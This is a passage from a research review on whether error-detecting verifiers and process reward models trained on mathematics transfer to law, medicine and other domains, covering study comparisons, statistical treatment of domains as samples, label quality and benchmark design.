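| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 28% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 with AgentDebug, a method for agent failures | 35% | 42% | 58% |
| GPRM, 4 billion parameters | 38% | 44% | 60% |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 46% | 51% | 67% |

GPRM beat GPT-4.1 in all three settings, the best evidence in these studies that a detector trained on mathematics can outperform a prompted general model outside mathematics. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how the underlying Qwen3 models performed on these runs before training, so it is unclear how much the mathematics training contributed. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones might close the gap with a simple prompt, as they did on Who&When.

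In a second test, GPRM chose between answers to general questions by counting the steps it judged correct. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o mini. It was less accurate than GPT-4o mini in mathematics (0.71 against 0.81), the subject it was trained on, but more accurate in programming (0.65 against 0.54). On graduate-level science questions, the two were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.57.

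The next table compares the five studies by the three standards.

| Study | Better than before training? | Better than a prompted general model? | As good as training in the target subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | Not tested | Sometimes better than PaLM 2, never better than GPT-4 | Not tested |
| Zeng and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Pisano and Navigli | Not tested; better F1 than mathematics alone | Not tested | Not tested |
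| Chi and Wang | Yes | Not tested in mathematics | Probably not |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | Yes for agent errors, mixed for general questions | Not tested |

### Missing knowledge or a different mix of errors

A detector trained on mathematics may do badly in law because it lacks legal knowledge. Or it may have enough legal knowledge but have been trained to detect the wrong kinds of mistakes, such as miscalculations instead of misapplied rules.

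Some evidence supports the first explanation. Zeng and colleagues found that a multi-subject detector built on Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, did worse than one built on Llama. They attribute this to Qwen's weaker general knowledge, although the two models differ in other ways.

The large gain in law fits the second explanation better. VersaPRM trained on at most 500 law questions, which seems too few to teach much of the law needed for a different set of questions. More likely, the training taught the model which mistakes to look for, or how to use what it already knew. Planning problems contain no biology, so any real improvement on them must have come from something other than new biology facts. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues planted errors in the same proportions as PRM800K, and GPRM still did fairly well on agent runs, where the mix of errors is probably very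 different.

The pattern across subjects doesn't show whether transfer depends on similar knowledge or similar errors, because physics resembles mathematics in both. Theoretical work has not yet distinguished these explanations either. *VeriBound* (2026) derives limits on how well process reward models transfer, which depend on the accuracy of the training labels and on how much the tasks differ. But it measures task difference as a single quantity, which could be large because the tasks require different knowledge or because they involve different errors.

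Researchers could start with DeltaBench, which labels errors by type in several subjects. They could measure how often a detector trained on mathematics catches each type of error in mathematics, then use those rates to calculate its expected score on the mix of error types found in physics, chemistry and biology, as in the comparison of citation errors. If its actual score in those subjects were much lower, the different mix of errors could not fully explain the drop.

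An experiment could separate the two causes more directly. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate, a detector trained on mathematics finds 35% of the errors in medical solutions and one trained on medicine finds 60%. The researchers would make two changes separately:

- Give both detectors a page with the medical facts that each solution needs. If missing knowledge is the main problem, the gap of 25 points should shrink.
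- Retrain the first detector on mathematical solutions with a medical mix of errors, such as more misquoted theorems and fewer miscalculations. If the mix is the main problem, its detection rate in medicine should rise even though it has seen no medical text.

The researchers would need to train both detectors to use a page of facts, which they could do by adding similar pages to the training data. They would also have to adjust each detector's cut-off after every change to keep the false-alarm rate the same.

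## What a limited set of tasks can show about other tasks

Suppose researchers ran this experiment and found that missing knowledge caused most of the gap in medicine. They would know why the detector did badly on those medical solutions, but not whether the same is true in law or tax accounting. Most results on error detection have this limit, because a study can test only a few subjects and its readers often care about others.

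### Two kinds of claim

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, compares two possible titles for an imaginary study. The first says that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second says that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The second title is more interesting, but it makes a claim about thousands of untested words. Similarly, if a verifier detects more errors in 500 competition problems than in 500 bar-exam answers, that does not by itself show that it is better at checking mathematics than law.

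In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised generalising from a particular set of test items to items in general, and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that people spell the nouns better, because those nouns happened to be easier. Another researcher draws different words and finds the opposite. Both results will replicate with new participants as long as the words stay the same. Testing more people makes each researcher surer about the chosen words but gives little more evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

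A factor is "fixed" if the researcher cares only about the values in the study, and "random" if those values are a sample from a larger group. Clark complained that researchers treated their participants as a sample but not the words they tested them on. Simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) showed that tests that treat only the participants or only the words as a sample can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. *The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) argues that psychologists still rarely treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as samples, even when they clearly want to generalise beyond them.

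Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. A small change in the wording of the question raised its accuracy to 76.2%. Keeping the original wording but replacing "mango" and "peach" in the lists with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. The margin of 4.4 points covers only the variation from list to list, so it is a lower bound on the uncertainty about GPT-4's ability to count.

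Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen set. Researchers can then generalise from 500 competition problems to others of the same kind, but not to law, because no legal question could have been drawn. To generalise to other domains, they have to sample the domains themselves.

### Treating domains as a sample

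In an invented example, a verifier has detection rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in five domains, with 200 flawed solutions in each. The uncertainty of the average, 0.66, depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Quantity | Formula for the 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in these five domains | p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| Average rate over all domains like these | p ± t₄ s/√k | 0.66 ± 0.26 |
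| Rate in one new domain | p ± t₃ √(τ² + s²/k) | 0.66 ± 0.72 |

Here p is the average rate, n is the 1,000 flawed solutions, k is the five domains, and s is the standard deviation of the five rates (0.207). τ² is the variance between the domains' true rates. It equals s² minus the part due to testing only 200 solutions in each domain, or 0.043 − 0.001 = 0.042. The multipliers t₄ = 2.78 and t₃ = 3.18 replace 1.96 because five domains are too few to estimate the spread well.

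The prediction interval for a new domain runs below 0 and above 1, which is impossible for a rate. The same calculation on log odds, a scale without those limits, gives a range from about 0.06 to 0.99, so the five results barely narrow down the rate in a sixth domain.

Testing more solutions in the same five domains would hardly reduce the margin of error for domains in general. With 2,000 flawed solutions in each domain, that margin would stay close to 0.26, while the margin for these five domains would shrink from 0.03 to 0.01.

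In the 2025 tests by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4o's error detection rates in medicine, graduate science, theorem questions and Python ranged from 48% to 82%. Treating these four datasets as a sample of tasks gives an average of 66%, with a margin of error of 25 points.

The margin of 0.03 assumes that the solutions are independent. The two wider intervals assume that the domains are a random sample and that their true rates follow a bell curve. This matters most for the prediction interval. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* uses the same formula to predict how well a medical forecasting model will work in a new but similar setting, and warns that it is only approximate. According to *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, the larger multiplier is an ad hoc allowance for uncertainty about τ².

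That uncertainty is large when there are few domains, as *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* also notes for medical studies. In the example, the data are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 0.12 to 0.5, the largest possible for a rate. The 95% is also an average over many repetitions of the whole study, as *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines it, so any single interval may cover more or far fewer than 95% of new domains.

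The least realistic assumption is that domains are drawn at random. Researchers choose domains that have answer keys, existing datasets and experts willing to label solutions. If errors are easier to find in such domains, the average will be too high, and none of these intervals accounts for that.

Sometimes a narrower claim is better. If a hospital uses a verifier on only five kinds of report and tests all five, it does not need to generalise to other kinds, and the 0.03 margin is the right one.

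### Solutions to the same problem

Solutions within a domain are often not independent either. Trojan-Bench, the olympiad grading test, has 48 solutions to only six problems. A grader that misunderstands one problem will probably misjudge several of the solutions to it.

The within-problem correlation ρ measures this. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance between and within groups. If every group has m members, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

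design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.1, so the 48 solutions carry about as much information as 15 independent ones (48/3.1). For a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error grows from 14 to 25 percentage points.

Twice as many solutions to the same six problems would be worth about 17 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 20, but 48 solutions to 12 problems would be worth about 25. New problems are therefore much more useful than extra solutions to old ones.

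The value of 0.3 is invented. Most values in education research lie between 0 and 0.2, but the range is wide, and six problems are too few for a good estimate.

Miller measured the effect on real tests. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large as treating all the questions as independent, so they gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with each problem in ten languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test.

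The design effect also applies to domains. In the five-domain example, the correlation within a domain is about 0.19. With 200 solutions per domain, even this correlation reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 solutions to about 26.

### What else changes with the domain

A study of many domains could estimate the average detection rate well and still not show why the rate differs between two of them, because the domains usually differ in more than subject.

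| What changes | How researchers can adjust for it | What the adjustment cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of errors | Compare each type separately, or reweight to a common mix | Types found in only one domain, and differences within a type |
| Difficulty | Match problems by how often a fixed group of models solves them | Two problems can be equally hard for different reasons |
| Length | Compare solutions with similar numbers of steps | A step in a proof may contain more or less than a step in a diagnosis |
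| Generator | Have the same models write solutions in every domain | A model may be strong in one domain and weak in another, so its errors differ |
| Base rate | Report detection and false-alarm rates instead of precision | A checker or labeller who expects many errors may become stricter |
| Prompt | Use the same set of prompts everywhere | A prompt may suit one domain better than another |
| Labellers | Use the same instructions and number of experts | Fields may have different standards for what counts as an error |

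Reweighting, which researchers used to compare citation errors in astrophysics and machine learning, works best when the subjects differ only in their mix of problems. Suppose that a verifier detects 80% of errors on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, in both mathematics and medicine. If 70% of the mathematical errors but only 30% of the medical ones are on easy problems, the verifier will detect 71% of errors in mathematics and 59% in medicine. Reweighting the results so that both subjects have the same mix of easy and hard problems removes this 12-point gap.

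In real data, reweighting rarely removes the whole gap. For the citation errors, it removed only about a quarter. Reweighting also fails when a type of error is missing from one domain, because that domain has no detection rate for it. For example, if the mathematical solutions contain no misread drug labels, they cannot be used to estimate how often a checker would catch one.

Matching questions by difficulty can also make the sample less representative, because researchers might need to pick unusually hard mathematics problems to match an average medical question. Some of those problems will seem hard only because the models happened to fail on them. Researchers can reduce this error by using one set of attempts to choose the problems and another to measure their difficulty. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* raises a related concern about psychology, where researchers'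 freedom to choose which items to test, among other decisions, can produce false positives.

Slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that researchers do not always choose words at random. If they carefully match the words across conditions, the sets differ less, and a test that treats only the participants as a sample can be enough. This is a good argument for matching solutions when comparing two verifiers or two prompts, but matched solutions from two domains are still evidence about only those two domains.

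### Labels are better in some subjects than in others

Wrong labels can also create a gap in measured detection rates between subjects. Suppose a verifier flags 90% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones in every subject. Its measured detection rate will be 86% in a subject where 5% of the solutions labelled as flawed are actually sound, and 66% in a subject where 30% are.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The table covers only the questions that did not pass the first check, so it does not give error rates for the whole exam.

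| Subject | Reference answers judged valid | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 67% | 70% wrong |
| Mathematics | 60% | 66% wrong |
| Biology and medicine | 59% | 66% wrong |
| Physics | under 30% | 67% uncertain, 11% wrong |
| Engineering; humanities and social science | under 30% | about 73–77% uncertain, almost none wrong |

Reviewers could usually decide whether a worked solution was right in mathematics and medicine, where they often judged it wrong, but they usually could not decide in engineering and the humanities. Part of this difference comes from the procedure, because the team tried to repair questions only in subjects where it thought experts could settle the answer. The difference is still a problem for any comparison of subjects, because researchers who discard uncertain items will discard far more in some subjects than in others, and the items left may be unusually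 easy to judge.

Correcting the exam's faulty problems and answers raised models' accuracy on those questions by 30 to 40 points, which means that many of the models' apparent mistakes were due to errors in the exam.

An expert's labels can also depend on what the expert expects. For their medical dataset, Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each question and evaluate GPT-4's solution. After 149 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20% of these questions right. The clinician who worked on the whole set had agreed with GPT-4's answers 69.1% of the time before this, and 57.6% afterwards. The other clinicians, who shared the second role, agreed with GPT-4 about as often as before. The later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, but labellers who know that a model makes many errors in a domain may well find more of them.

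### Items chosen because a model failed

Recchia and colleagues chose the medical questions so that GPT-4 would fail 80% of them. For the Python dataset, they kept only bugs that GPT-4 had missed. For the graduate science questions, they asked experts to make the flawed solutions subtle enough to fool non-experts. The theorem questions had no comparable filter. Differences in detection rates between these datasets therefore partly reflect how difficult the researchers tried to make each one.

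Such filters also distort comparisons between verifiers. Suppose verifiers A and B each detect 70% of bugs, and their misses are independent. On a test made up only of bugs that A missed, B will still detect 70%. A will detect none if it always repeats its verdicts, or a few if some of its misses were due to chance. The two verifiers are equally good, but the test makes A look much worse. Models related to A will probably also do badly, because they share some of its mistakes.

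Researchers can avoid this by choosing items with models that they do not later test, or by publishing results on the unfiltered items too.

### Tests without sound solutions

Like the collections of failed agent runs, some tests of written reasoning contain only flawed items. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,997 short chains of thought about images, in six domains, each with one error planted by GPT-5. Models had to classify each error as a misread image, misused knowledge, a misunderstood question or faulty reasoning. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right in 66.7% of cases when it was told that there was an error, and in 61.4% when it could also answer "no error".

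The test cannot measure false alarms, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore cannot show whether a model that rarely answers "no error" is good at finding errors or flags nearly everything, as several models did on FinVerBench.

The errors are also unusually clear. The researchers started with 10,000 chains and discarded about 80% of them, including any whose error could plausibly belong to more than one type. This filtering makes the labels reliable, but it may leave out many of the errors that are hardest to judge in practice.

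### LLM judges as scorers

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) breaks down a score from LLM judges into the effects of the system under test, the test item, the judge, and every combination of these. The combination of system and judge is especially important because it covers cases where a judge favours one system's explanations, as a Claude judge might have favoured other Claude models in FindTheFlaws.

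Only adding judges reduces this error, because each judge has the same preference on every test item. If judges' preferences for each checker have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two checkers' scores will have a standard error of at least 5.7 points with one judge, however many items there are. With four judges, that minimum falls to 2.8 points.

The same applies to subjects. A judge that accepts loosely worded explanations more readily in law than in mathematics can create a gap in results between the two subjects, and testing more solutions in each will not remove it.

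### Ageing

Test sets also become less informative as models improve. GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, both from March 2023, wrote the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments in FindTheFlaws. Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, so a verifier that does well on these arguments may do worse on reasoning from 2026 models.

Published test items can also end up in a model's training data. Ball and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4's training data included a marker string from BIG-bench, a large public benchmark. They avoided this problem in their counting task by generating new lists for every trial. The problem is harder to avoid with expert-labelled medical solutions, because new ones are expensive.

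Results may go out of date faster in some subjects than in others. In MR-Ben, o1-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics but slightly behind in medicine and biology. After two years of training aimed at mathematics, an old comparison between mathematics and medicine may be wrong about the size of the gap and even about which subject models do better in.

### The case for narrow benchmarks

Narrow benchmarks let researchers hold the subject, readers and instructions fixed and change one thing at a time, as Park and colleagues did with planted omissions and contradictions. This can show what causes readers to miss errors, which a broad but uncontrolled comparison usually cannot. Their labels are also more reliable when the subject has clear answers.

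Model rankings may carry over to other tasks even when scores don't. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this case for ImageNet, a test of image recognition. A model's error rate on ImageNet poorly predicts its error rate on other sets of images, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on those other sets. If the same were true of error detection, a team could use a mathematics test to choose a verifier for medicine.

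Studies of other abilities give mixed support for generalizing from a limited set of tasks. *SHELF* (2026) compares embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting, on artificial library records and two collections of real ones. For an early group of models, rankings on the artificial records had correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 with rankings on the real collections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Position* (2026) also found stable rankings on two language model benchmarks, but on tables of data, rankings often reversed when the choice of domains changed, because different methods suited different kinds of dataset.

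Other results are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six to seven places in the rankings between common-sense tests and the tasks people might use those tests to choose models for. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports reversed rankings even between sets of questions meant to test the same skill. Answer format can also affect rankings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with another project's on the same benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four that were sensitive to answer format. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these correlations are rough.

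The scores that Shi and colleagues published allow a more direct test, because the same 12 models identified types of error in six domains. The table shows how closely the models' ranking in mathematics and logic matches their ranking in each of the other domains. The right-hand column includes only the six models with the best overall scores.

| Domain compared with mathematics | Rank correlation, all 12 models | Six best models |
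|---|---|---|
| Data and analytics | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Earth and environment | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Physics and engineering | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Chemistry and materials | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Biology and healthcare | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Across all 12 models, the mathematics ranking predicts the data analysis ranking well but the biology and healthcare rankings badly. Qwen-VL-Max ranked eighth in mathematics and first in biology, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked fifth in mathematics and tenth in biology.

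Some of the correlations are high because a few models were weak in almost every domain. Among the six best models, the correlation between mathematics and data analysis scores drops from 0.93 to 0.49. Chance probably explains part of this drop, since these models' mathematics scores span only 5 points and each has a margin of error of about 5 points. But people usually choose a verifier from among strong models, and a mathematics test that cannot separate them is little help in choosing one for any domain.

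The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam had a similar effect. On the full exam, seven models' scores rose by 8 to 12 points, but their ranking did not change. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

Rankings therefore seem most likely to carry over when the models differ widely and the domains are similar. But even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best verifier is good enough. A hospital deciding whether doctors can stop checking a model's advice needs to know how many errors the verifier will miss, not just that other verifiers would miss more.

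### A study that could support a general claim

To make a claim about tasks in general, researchers would first have to define which tasks they mean. They could list, say, 150 kinds of work in which people rely on a model's written reasoning, such as checking a lease or planning a drug dose, and then draw 30 at random instead of choosing those with convenient data.

The number of domains matters more than the number of solutions. The table assumes that the standard deviation between domains is 0.2, about the same as in the five-domain example, and that each solution is to a different problem.

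| Domains | Flawed solutions in each | Total | Margin for the average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 1,200 | ± 25.1 points |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | ± 8.8 points |
| 24 | 240 | 5,760 | ± 8.5 points |

The rest of the design would deal with the other differences between domains.

- The same group of current generators would write solutions in every domain. The errors would be natural, and the test would include sound solutions.
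- At least two experts would label each solution without knowing how often the generators fail. The researchers would keep the solutions on which experts disagreed and report them separately.
- The researchers would record each error's type, what a checker needs in order to see it, the length of the solution and the difficulty of the problem.
- Several verifiers would judge the same solutions, with several prompts and repeated runs. If two verifiers' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same solutions halves the variance of the difference between them.
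- The researchers would report detection and false-alarm rates for each domain, and compare detection at the same false-alarm rate.

A pilot study could show how many prompts and runs are necessary. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to do this with generalizability theory. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from prompts, models, runs and their combinations, then calculate how precise a larger study would be with different numbers of prompts, models and runs. They treat the models as a sample if the claim is about capable models in general, and as fixed if it is only about the models in the study.

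The analysis could extend the approach in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which treats models as fixed and questions as a sample, and reproduces Miller's formulas as special cases. A study of domains would treat the domains as a sample too. *DEPART* (2026) uses this kind of statistical model for 7 language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It had only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so it could not separate a real three-way effect from noise, which is a reason to repeat runs. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) uses repeated runs and resampled test items to separate variation within a language from variation between languages.

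Testing more domains would make the average more precise, but domains would still differ from one another, so the prediction interval for a new one would still be about ± 0.42 with 24 domains and ± 0.39 with an unlimited number. To narrow it further, the researchers would have to explain why domains differ. If the types of error, difficulty and access to sources accounted for three quarters of the variance between domains, the interval around a prediction based on them would shrink to about ± 0.2.

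The researchers could test such an explanation by fitting it to 24 of the 30 domains and predicting the detection rate in each of the other six, with a 95% interval. They would publish the predictions before anyone checked solutions in those six domains, much as *SHELF* fixed its rule for success before running most of its tests. If the intervals were accurate, two or more of the six rates would fall outside them only about 3% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the explanation does not extend to new domains.
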